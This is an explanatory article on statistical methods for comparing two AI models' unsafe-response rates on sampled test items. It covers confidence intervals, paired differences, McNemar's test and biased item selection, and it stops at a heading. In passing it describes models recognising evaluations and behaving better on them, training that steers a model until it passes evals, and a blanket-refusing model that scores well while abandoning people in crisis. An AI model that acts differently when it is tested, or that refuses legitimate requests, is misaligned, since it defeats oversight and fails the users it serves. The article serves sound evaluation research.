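# Statistical inference for comparing the safety of AI models on sampled test items

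## What is compared when one model is called safer than another?

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test a new model for safety before they release it and often report the result as a comparison with an older model. A developer can test a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, while users will send millions, so claiming that the new model is safer requires statistical inference from the tested inputs to untested ones. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), when the company says that a model is "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

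An eval, short for evaluation, tests a model on a list of items. Each item is one test case, which may be a prompt, a scripted conversation, or a task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). The model responds to each item, and a grader, either a person or another AI model, decides whether the response is unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of a model's responses that the grader marks unsafe. Anthropic includes the severity of harm in its definition of what a safety eval measures, but a plain unsafe rate ignores severity, so a slightly wrong drug dose and working instructions for self-harm each count once.

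The "someone" in Anthropic's phrase is usually the developer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a routine in which the company finds a failure in a model, builds a fixed set of tasks around it, and tracks scores on those tasks across model generations. One exception came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's released models and published the findings.

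A model can also answer the same item differently on two tries. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then, in ordinary use, draws one at random, so two responses can diverge after a few words. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a synthesis of research on this variability, lists three other causes: hardware that does not repeat a calculation exactly, randomness in the environment where an agent works, and the evaluation procedure itself. If a model responds unsafely to an item one time in five, testing that item once will usually miss the unsafe response.

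### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model, A, is safer than its old model, B. The developer writes 100 scenarios, of which 75 are single requests and 25 are long conversations, and words each one four ways to make 400 items. Each model answers each item once. The long conversations are included because people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, and a model that handles the first message safely may fail by the fifth. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports that Anthropic gives the same reason.

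| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| A safe | 22 | 354 | 376 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

If A's unsafe rate is 6% and B's is 9%, we know without statistics that A gave fewer unsafe responses to these items on this occasion. It is harder to determine what else we can conclude from those rates.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each experiment measured and which claims the measurement supports. Batalis, a biochemist writing with the research centre CSET, gives the example of a treatment after which cells contain less of some protein. The treatment may have suppressed production of the protein, or the cells may be breaking it down faster, but the experiment measured only the amount. Similarly, the gap between A and B could be due to better safety training, a tendency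 to refuse more requests of every kind, or a sample of scenarios that happened to favour one model.

The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to. One candidate here is model A's unsafe rate minus model B's if both answered every item in the item population, the wider set of possible items that the 400 test items represent. An analyst could instead care only about these 400 items, but we will use the item population for now.

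The estimand must also specify the setting in which the models run. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic compared how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, Sonnet 5.5 did so slightly less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%). On the chat site claude.ai, where standing instructions direct the model to engage even-handedly, it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%). Both results are valid for their own settings. They measure even-handedness rather than harm, but a comparison of two models on harm could depend on the setting in the same way.

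### Sampling error

Had the developer written a different 100 scenarios, A might have come out at 5% or at 7.5%. The distance between an estimate and the true value that arises only because the study saw a sample is sampling error. Its typical size is the standard error, and for a rate the formula is short:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of independent observations. If all 400 items are independent, A's standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points, and B's is about 1.4. That assumption is doubtful because the items include four wordings of one scenario. Because n is under a square root, the developer would need four times as many items, or 1,600, to halve these standard errors.

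A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the developer repeated the whole study many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval is 3.7% to 8.3% for A and 6.2% to 11.8% for B.

Readers of charts easily confuse standard errors with confidence intervals. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies mostly draw error bars of one standard error to each side, if they draw them at all. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but people tend to read it as nearly certain to do so. In the invented data, A's one-standard-error bar ends at 7.2% and B's begins at 7.6%, so A looks clearly safer, but their 95% intervals overlap by two percentage points.

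Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is also a poor test. Arawjo points out that two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. It is better to compute an interval for the difference itself. A's rate minus B's is −3 percentage points. If each model had answered its own separate set of 400 independent items, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, and the interval would run from −6.6 to +0.6. Most of that range favours A, but it also includes zero and small differences in B's favour. This calculation is crude because it ignores that both models answered the same items.

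### Testing for a difference

A significance test uses the same information to make a decision. It starts with a null hypothesis, a statement that the data must contradict before anyone accepts the claim. This is usually that A and B have the same unsafe rate in the item population. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed. The crude calculation above gives a p-value of about 0.11, so if the models were equally safe, about one study in nine would still find a gap of three points or more in either direction.

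By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, and by that standard the developer could not yet announce an improvement. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equally safe, so it does not measure the probability that they are, although people often misread it as an 11% probability. A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that the models are equally safe. The interval runs from −6.6 to +0.6, and a difference of −6.6 would be a large improvement.

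A test of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The developer may declare a difference where none exists (a false positive, or type I error) or fail to detect one that does exist (a false negative, or type II error). The 0.05 threshold limits false positives to about 5% of studies in which the models are equal, but it does not limit false negatives. If the true rates are 6% and 9%, a crude test with 400 items per model would miss the difference about 64% of the time. Neither mistake is always worse. A false positive could lead the developer to deploy a model for an improvement that isn't real, while a false negative could keep a safer model out of use.

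Most researchers who publish benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) have not used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. They selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts coded what each one did. They found that 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo and others cite this as the share that ran statistical tests, and Bean and colleagues use the same wording later in their paper. But the figure includes papers that reported only an uncertainty estimate, so the share that ran a test may well be smaller.

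The figure is a limited guide to current safety claims. The review left out benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review, and only 8.1% of the papers concerned alignment, the field that studies whether models behave as people intend. Agreement between two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers was moderate, so the figure is probably not accurate to the decimal place. Practice may also be improving. Arawjo reports seeing more error bars from developers lately, and Ryan lists reporting uncertainty among Anthropic's three priorities for other developers.

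### Errors that more items do not remove

Everything so far concerns sampling error, which shrinks as the number of independent items grows. Adding items does not reduce bias, which is a tendency of the whole procedure to err in one direction. Suppose that A recognises many of the items as tests and behaves better on them, so that its unsafe rate is 6% on the test but 10% in real use. A million items of the same kind would reduce the standard error to about 0.02 of a percentage point, but the estimate would still be about 6%, four points too low.

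A bias that shifts both models' measured rates by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison, because subtraction cancels it. But old and new models may not share their biases equally. OpenAI observes that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test and its purpose) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what most people would expect. Models that scored better on the eval still tended to do better in production, so in that study the eval remained useful for comparing models even though its estimates of their rates were inaccurate.

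The choice of items can bias a comparison. The standard error formula assumes that items are drawn at random from the item population, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew at least some of their items at random. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever datasets were available. Developers also often write safety evals in response to failures they have already seen. If they based the 100 scenarios on B's failures, the list would contain more of B's weak spots than a neutral list would, and A would look safer even if it were no safer overall.

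Training can also produce this tilt. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on the system card for Claude 4 (Anthropic's report on its testing of those models), objected that the company ran the same evals on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to steer it. If training continues until the model passes enough evals, the released model will pass them by construction. The system card does not state this stopping rule, which is nostalgebraist's inference. Wherever such a rule operates, a score that helped to select a model is no longer an independent check on it. Running the same 400 items again would not help. Fresh items that played no part in training would help, though less if they closely resembled the old ones.

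The scoring rule may also reward the wrong behavior. Ryan reports Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm, where a model that refused every request would do well on a refusal-based test but leave a person in crisis without support. Anthropic also warns that results can change between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. Batalis shows why with the example that naming the capital of Laos unaided is a different task from picking it out of a list where the other three cities are London, Paris and Rome.

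### The analyst's choices

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, advises authors to state the intended interpretation, the population, the test protocol and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a real difference between models. For A and B, the analyst must say whether the conclusion concerns only these 400 items or the wider population they were sampled from. The four wordings of a scenario will tend to give similar results, so the 400 items may amount to closer to 100 independent observations. A null hypothesis of "no difference" suits a developer who wants to announce an improvement. A developer who only needs to know that replacing B will do no harm must test a different hypothesis, and must first decide how large an increase in the unsafe rate would still count as no worse.

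"Model A" is also ambiguous. It may mean one checkpoint (the fixed set of trained weights that the developer tested) or the training procedure that produced those weights. The same procedure with another random seed might have produced a model with an unsafe rate of 8%. A grader slightly more lenient towards A's style of writing could create the whole gap, which is 12 responses. Finally, the analyst has to say where A will be used. Long conversations make up a quarter of the test, but they might make up nearly all of the traffic in a companionship app.

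## To which test items is the conclusion meant to apply?

The confidence intervals calculated above for A and B treat the 400 items as a sample from a wider population of items, which is right if the conclusion is about that population. But a developer might want to know only how the two models differ on these 400 items. The same data allow a much more certain answer to that question, sometimes with no sampling error.

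*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two quantities separately. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. With unsafe rates in place of accuracy, benchmark accuracy corresponds to the difference between A and B on the fixed list, and generalized accuracy corresponds to the difference over the item population.

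Keller and colleagues analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the other questions the benchmark might have contained. A statistical model of items and models can narrow them but requires extra assumptions. All three benchmarks test capabilities rather than safety, so the results don't show how often a safety comparison would change in this way. The reasoning still applies to any score that averages over items.

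Evaluators often report one average without saying whether it estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, which for safe-or-unsafe scores is the formula from the previous section. NIST finds that it gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An analyst who uses it is therefore treating the test items as a sample from a larger population, perhaps without noticing.

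### The same three points, with and without sampling error

Let aᵢ be the probability that A responds unsafely to item i, and bᵢ the same probability for B. Then:

difference on the fixed list = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the 400 items

difference in the population = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over every item in the population

Suppose that each model always answers a given item the same way. Every aᵢ and bᵢ is then 0 or 1, and one response is enough to determine it. If the developer repeated the test on the same items, A would again give 24 unsafe responses and B would again give 36. The difference on the fixed list is therefore exactly −3 percentage points, with a standard error of zero, and no significance test is needed. As an estimate of the difference in the population, −3 points still has the crude standard error of about 1.9 points calculated above, because another sample of 400 items might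 have included fewer that B answers unsafely or more that A does.

Real models vary from one try to the next, so in practice the fixed-list difference has some error too:

standard error on the fixed list = √( sum of [ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) ] ) / 400

If A had a 6% chance of failing every item and B a 9% chance, this standard error would also be 1.9 points, the largest value possible at these rates. Suppose instead that A fails 40 of the items 60% of the time and never fails the rest, and that B does the same with 60 items. The average unsafe rates are still 6% and 9%, but the standard error falls to 1.2 points. With one response per item, the developer cannot tell which pattern is real without running the items again.

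Sampling error also shrinks when the sample covers much of the population. Suppose again that each model always answers a given item the same way. If only 500 items existed and the developer drew 400 of them at random, A's standard error would drop from 1.2 points to about 0.5. The general correction is to multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of items sampled and N is the size of the population. The correction makes no practical difference for a broad safety claim, because people can phrase harmful requests in so many ways.

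### Coleman, Clark and the choice of words

Psychologists who study language argued over this problem long before it came up in testing chatbots. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964 and Herbert Clark took up in 1973. Two experimenters disagree about whether people perform some task, such as spelling, better with nouns or with verbs, when in fact there is no difference. Each experimenter draws a random set of nouns and verbs and gives that set to all the participants. One finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns, and the other finds one for verbs.

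Both results are correct for the words that the experimenters used. The first experimenter happened to draw easy nouns, and people spell those nouns better than those verbs. Only adding more words would help. Recruiting more participants makes matters worse, because it gives a more precise estimate of the same accidental difference.

Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An analyst who treats words as a fixed effect assumes that the choice of words makes no difference to the result. An analyst who treats them as a random effect regards them as a sample from a population, so the uncertainty includes the chance variation in which words were drawn. Clark wrote that "almost everyone" had committed the fallacy (quoted in *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*).

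Researchers could avoid the fallacy by limiting their conclusions to the items they tested, but few want to. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a neuroimaging paper, quotes Coleman's view that many studies "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the words in the experiment. It gives the example of a hypothetical paper whose title says that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would rather write "nouns" and "verbs". Most developers would likewise prefer to write that model A is safer, instead of writing only that it did better on 400 listed items.

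Clark's remedy was a test that allows for the sampling of participants and of words together. It combines two statistics. F1 comes from each participant's average over the words, so a large F1 suggests that new participants would show the same effect with the same words. F2 comes from each word's average over the participants, so a large F2 suggests that the same participants would show it with new words. The combination is:

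minF′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

Many researchers required F1 and F2 each to be significant instead of combining them into minF′. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, showed that this rule is biased towards finding effects. If F1 and F2 are both 6 and the threshold is about 4, each is significant, but minF′ is 36/12, or 3, which is below the threshold.

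Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), simulated experiments and found that in extreme cases F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. With a threshold of 0.05, that means finding an effect in at least half of the experiments where none exists. They also found that minF′ is very conservative when the words differ little from one another, so a researcher who always used it would miss real effects.

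Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that the right analysis depends on the design. If every word appears in both conditions, a hard word affects both equally, and much of the problem goes away. The comparison of A and B has this design because both models answered all 400 items, so any difficulty that an item poses equally to both models cancels out. Any difficulty that differs between the models remains, and it depends on which items are on the list. A alone failed 10 items and B alone failed 22, but another list might have given 15 and 17. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses a similar complication, in which only some of the items show the effect.

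Ball and colleagues looked for the fallacy in claims about GPT-4. They asked it to count how often one word appeared in a list containing only two different words, and generated 500 random lists for each version of the task. With lists of 20 words, GPT-4 counted "mango" among "peach" correctly 48.2% of the time, but "airedale" among "aspidistra" only 29.6% of the time. Slightly rewording the mango question raised its accuracy to 76.2%. The conventional 95% margin of error, which accounts only for the random choice of lists, is about 4.4 points either way. Ball and colleagues conclude that such a margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

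GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may count more consistently. The study also measured one model's accuracy, not the difference in accuracy between two models. An equal shift in both models' accuracy would leave that difference unchanged.

### Can anyone define the item population?

In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's complaint from words to everything else an experimenter could have chosen differently, such as the task or the instructions. He argued that psychologists draw broad verbal conclusions from statistics that justify only narrow ones. Yarkoni (2022) responded to the article's 38 commentaries together in *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis*.

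Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reject the diagnosis. They object that nobody can define the full set of possible measurements of an abstract concept such as memory, because that set is endless. They also deny that a concept is just the collection of its measurements. In their view, psychologists already have established ways to judge how far a finding generalizes, by trying to falsify or confirm a theory's predictions. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) is a milder criticism. It welcomes Yarkoni's concern but finds his pessimism unwarranted, and recommends incremental steps and meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies.

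The objection about the undefined universe applies to safety testing. Nobody has a list of all the requests a person might make for harmful help, and people keep inventing new ones. NIST's definition of generalized accuracy refers to questions "similar to those in the benchmark", which leaves open what counts as similar. A developer can define the population more narrowly, as all the scenarios its writers might have produced under the same instructions. If the 100 scenarios behave like a random draw from that population, a standard error can describe how far off the result might be. No standard error covers the uncertainty in generalizing from that population to harmful requests in general.

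Lakens and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who claims to have sampled "safety" itself, but it doesn't justify a general claim based on a fixed list. A developer who followed their falsificationist approach would predict that A is safer than B in every type of scenario, then search for a type where A is worse. If A did worse in the long conversations, that prediction would be false even though A's average was better.

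### Items chosen because a model failed them

Even for the narrower population, the developer's items must resemble random draws. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a model's empirical error, which is its average error on the evaluation data, from its expected error on randomly sampled data it has not seen. Inferring the expected error from the empirical error requires evaluation data that are independent of the models. Training a model on the test items violates this condition, and so does choosing the items by looking at a model's answers, even if no model trains on them.

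Safety teams have a sensible reason to choose items that way. A prompt that every model handles safely gives no information about which model is safer, so a team may write many prompts and keep those that some model failed. OpenAI's routine, described above, also starts from a model's failures. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses a related worry in psychology, where experimenters choose stimuli from a larger pool. It considers this practice in the context of other flexible choices that can make even impossible results look statistically significant.

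Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidate prompts to compare two identical models, A and B, each of which fails any prompt at random 10% of the time. The team runs B on all 1,000 and keeps only the 100 or so prompts that B failed. It then runs A on those prompts and compares the results with B's recorded answers. B's recorded failure rate on them is 100% because of how they were selected. A fails about 10 of the 100, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%, so it looks far safer than B although the two models are identical. Starting with 10,000 candidates would narrow the interval but lead to the same false conclusion.

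Rerunning B on the kept prompts solves the problem here. B failed those 100 prompts by chance, so on a second try it fails about 10 of them, as A does. But a rerun removes only the part of the bias that comes from chance. If B fails certain prompts every time, it will fail them again. In all four patterns in the table, each model fails 10% of the 1,000 candidates on average. "Its own" means that the two models' weak prompts overlap only by chance.

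| Pattern of failures | B, recorded | B, rerun | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models have a 10% chance of failing every prompt | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Each model has its own 200 weak prompts and fails them half the time | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Each model has its own 100 weak prompts and always fails them | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Both models have the same 100 weak prompts and always fail them | 100% | 100% | 100% |

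In the second row, all the kept prompts come from B's 200 weak ones. About a fifth of them are weak prompts for A as well, and A fails half of that fifth, which gives 10%. The rerun shrinks the false gap from 90 points to 40 but doesn't close it. For two models with the same average failure rate and a large pool of candidates, the gap that remains after a rerun is:

A's rate − B's rerun rate ≈ ( Cov(a, b) − Var(b) ) / mean of b

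Here a and b are the chances that models A and B fail each candidate prompt. The variance Var(b) is larger when B's failures are concentrated on a few prompts, and the covariance Cov(a, b) is larger when A tends to fail the same prompts as B. The gap disappears if B is equally likely to fail every prompt, or if A has the same chance as B of failing each one. A rerun is therefore enough for comparing two copies of one model, but probably not for comparing a new model with an old one. New training usually changes which prompts a model tends to fail, and a list of B's failures will miss prompts that only A tends to fail.

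A few such items can affect the comparison. Suppose the developer in the invented example had included 13 items because B failed them by chance in a trial, and had kept the trial answers in the data. B would have 13 failures on these items and A about one, which would account for the whole gap of 12 responses.

A team can keep its hard prompts and still avoid the bias if it also keeps a random share of the others. Suppose it keeps the 100 prompts that B failed and a random 90 of the 900 that B passed. Each of the 90 counts ten times, because it represents ten candidates. If both models have a 10% chance of failing every prompt, A fails about 10 in the first group and 9 in the second, so its estimated rate is (10 + 9 × 10) / 1,000, or 10%. B's rate is 100 / 1,000, also 10%, and the team doesn't need to rerun B to calculate it. The method works only if the team recorded how many prompts it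 discarded and why.

### When the fixed list is the right target

Sometimes the conclusion needs to apply only to the items on the test. If a regulator required every model to take one 400-item test and set a maximum unsafe rate on it, a developer deciding whether A would pass would need to know only A's unsafe rate on those items. Similarly, a developer with 50 prompts that led to real incidents wants to know whether the new model still fails those 50. Although the developer chose the prompts because B failed them, fresh runs of both models give an unbiased estimate of the difference on the kept prompts. This is true in every row of the table above, including the rows where the same runs would give a misleading estimate for the population.

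PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets hidden from their developers. Hiding the data guards against training on the test, but it does not make the items a random sample of a wider set, so even an official result may not support a claim about other items. In school testing, a fixed form can be used to measure more than performance on its own questions. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* describes the organisation's interim assessments as fixed forms, each of which samples a larger body of content. Students of equal ability should get the same result whichever items they take.

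NIST lets evaluators choose the measure and asks only that they state it. The developer in the invented example could report that A gave 12 fewer unsafe responses than B on its list of 400 items. If each model always gives the same response to the same item, that statement needs no confidence interval. If the developer tells users that A is safer, the claim covers requests that nobody tested. The developer then needs an interval for the item population and an account of how it chose the 400 items, and even those would not cover a change in what users ask after release.

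## How is a difference tested when both models answer the same items?

The crude calculation for A and B gave a p-value of about 0.11, but it did not account for both models answering the same 400 items. Accounting for this gives a p-value of about 0.03 from the same responses. For now, we assume that all 400 items are independent, although each scenario appears in four wordings.

### The variance of a difference

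*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models item by item instead of by their averages. If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0, the paired difference for an item is A's score minus B's. It is +1 on the 10 items that only A failed, −1 on the 22 that only B failed, and 0 on the other 368. These differences average −12/400, or −3 percentage points, which is also the difference between the two unsafe rates. Pairing therefore changes the standard error but not the estimate.

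The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. For a paired difference, that distance is A's distance from A's mean minus B's distance from B's mean. Squaring it produces one term for each model and a cross term:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two distances, and it is positive when the models tend to fail the same items. If the models answer separate random sets of items, there is no covariance and the last term disappears. The two standard errors are:

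unpaired standard error = √( [ Var(A) + Var(B) ] / n )

paired standard error = √( [ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] / n )

In the example, Var(A) is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 and Var(B) is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819. If the models' failures were unrelated, both models would fail about 2 of the 400 items. Both failed 14, so the covariance is 14/400 − 0.06 × 0.09 = 0.0296. In the table, z is the difference divided by its standard error.

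| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per item | 0.1383 | 0.0791 |
| Standard error | 1.86 points | 1.41 points |
| z | −1.61 | −2.13 |
| p-value | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 95% interval | −6.6 to +0.6 | −5.8 to −0.2 |

Without pairing, the developer would have needed about 700 items for each model to reach a standard error of 1.41 points. Pairing requires fewer items because subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item cancels out the difficulty they share.

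Pairing cannot remove the randomness in each model's own responses. Miller splits a score into the model's average score on that item over endless tries and the luck of one try. Luck on A's try has nothing to do with luck on B's, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The covariance depends only on whether the items that A is likely to fail are also the ones that B is likely to fail. (Running each item several times reduces the luck, at a cost that belongs with the choice of sample size.)

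### How far do models fail the same items?

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For A and B it is 0.44. Anyone who knows it can get the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

If the two models' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12 for each model, Miller mistakenly reports that pairing cuts the total from 1/6 to 1/9, a reduction of one third. His formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half.

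Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular evals. With equal variances, pairing would remove 30% to 70% of the variance and shorten the confidence interval by 16% to 45%, without further testing. But the figures are two years old, and the evals Anthropic had in mind mostly test knowledge and reasoning. The correlations might be lower on safety evals, such as tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

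Newer evidence on safety items suggests that the correlation is higher when the two models are more closely related. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested small models on adversarial prompts that asked for harmful content. Some pairs shared a base model, which is the network before training in refusal and other chat behaviour, while others had different base models built from the same data recipe. The correlation across prompts was about 0.18 higher for pairs that shared a base model. To check that the AI grader had not created this gap, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand and still found a gap of 0.16, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.29.

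A gap of that size would matter to the developer. If A and B share a base model and correlate at 0.44, a model built on a new base might correlate with B at only 0.26. With the same two unsafe rates, the paired standard error would rise from 1.41 to 1.61 points and the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06. The models in that experiment had about a billion parameters, so the gap may differ for frontier models.

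Some published correlations are much higher, but they are calculated across categories of harm rather than individual items. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared models' rates of unsafe responses in five categories, and most pairs of small models correlated between 0.69 and 0.97. These values are very noisy because each model has only five data points. Two models can also both do worst on cybercrime while failing different cybercrime prompts. Using such a correlation in the formula above could therefore make the standard error far too small. The developer can instead calculate the correlation directly from the 400 pairs of results.

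### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison

The separate 95% intervals for A and B overlap, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Both are correct calculations from the same table. The separate intervals depend only on the two unsafe rates, and those rates are compatible with very different amounts of agreement between the models:

| Items both failed | Only A failed | Only B failed | Correlation | Paired standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
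|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 36 | −0.08 | 1.93 | −6.8 to +0.8 |
| 2 | 22 | 34 | −0.01 | 1.86 | −6.7 to +0.7 |
| 14 | 10 | 22 | 0.44 | 1.41 | −5.8 to −0.2 |
| 24 | 0 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −4.7 to −1.3 |

A fails 24 items and B fails 36 in every row, so a chart with one error bar per model would look the same for each row. In the last row, A passes 12 of the items B fails and fails none that B passes, which is strong evidence of an improvement. In the first row, the models fail entirely different items, and the evidence is weak. Even in that row, accounting for pairing raises the standard error only from 1.86 to 1.93, because failures are too rare for the models' results to have a strong negative correlation.

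Requiring the two models' separate 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly. It requires a difference of at least 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), or 5.1 points here, while the unpaired test requires 3.6 points and the paired test 2.8. The paired standard error can never exceed SE_A + SE_B, so intervals that do not overlap always imply a significant paired difference, but the difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap.

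Outsiders often have only the two averages. If these are 6% and 9% on 400 items, they can tell only that the paired standard error is between 0.85 and 1.93 points. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations alongside the scores.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947, and it remains the usual choice for comparing two models on the same items. It uses only the items on which the models disagree. If A and B have the same unsafe rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. With b items that only A failed and c that only B failed, the test statistic is:

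χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For A and B, the statistic is (10 − 22)² / 32, or 4.5. Comparing it with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.034, nearly the same as the p-value from the paired z-test.

The other 368 items drop out of the test because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. The number of such items still affects the size of the difference. If the models disagreed on the same 32 items, split 10 to 22, in a test of 4,000 items, the p-value would be the same, but the gap in unsafe rates would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 3. A McNemar p-value should therefore be reported with the difference and its confidence interval.

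The p-value of 0.034 is approximate because it relies on the chi-square distribution. The exact version of the test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and computes the probability that 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 22. This gives a p-value of 0.0501, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, while the approximate p-value was well below it.

Recent papers on language models use several versions of the test. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the plain chi-square formula. The Ukrainian study subtracts 1 from the gap between the counts before squaring, a "continuity correction" that adjusts for counts being whole numbers. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), on Yiddish, uses the exact test. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) also uses it, because some of its counts of disagreements are small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo,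 2026) recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half of the probability of the observed split.

| Version | Calculation for A and B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 12² / 32 = 4.50 | 0.034 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 11² / 32 = 3.78 | 0.052 |
| Exact | chance of a split of 10 to 22 or worse | 0.050 |
| Mid-p | as exact, with half weight on 10 to 22 itself | 0.035 |

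The exact test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5% but misses more real differences than less strict tests, so it isn't automatically the better choice. Disagreements come in whole numbers, so no rule can have a false positive rate of exactly 5%. With 32 disagreements, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only for splits of 9 to 23 or more uneven, which two equally safe models would produce 2.0% of the time. The plain chi-square test also counts a 10 to 22 split as significant, which raises its false positive rate to 5.01%.

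The developer should choose a version before seeing the results, since here the choice determines whether the p-value falls below 0.05. A single response could also move the p-value across that threshold. The exact p-value would be 0.08 if A alone had failed one more item, and 0.03 if A alone had failed one fewer. Evidence this close to the threshold is better described as moderate than as significant or not significant.

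Pairing also leaves many close comparisons undecided. *DRBENCHER* (2026) used McNemar's test on 268 research questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% correctly and Gemini Flash 18.4%. The p-value was 0.243 for that comparison and below 0.001 for Claude against GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For four of the nine pairs, the benchmark had too few questions to give a paired test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same was true of 11 of the 40 pairs examined on another public leaderboard. These are tests of capability, where failures are common. Safety failures are rarer, so the same number of items will usually yield fewer disagreements between models.

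### When the normal approximation fails

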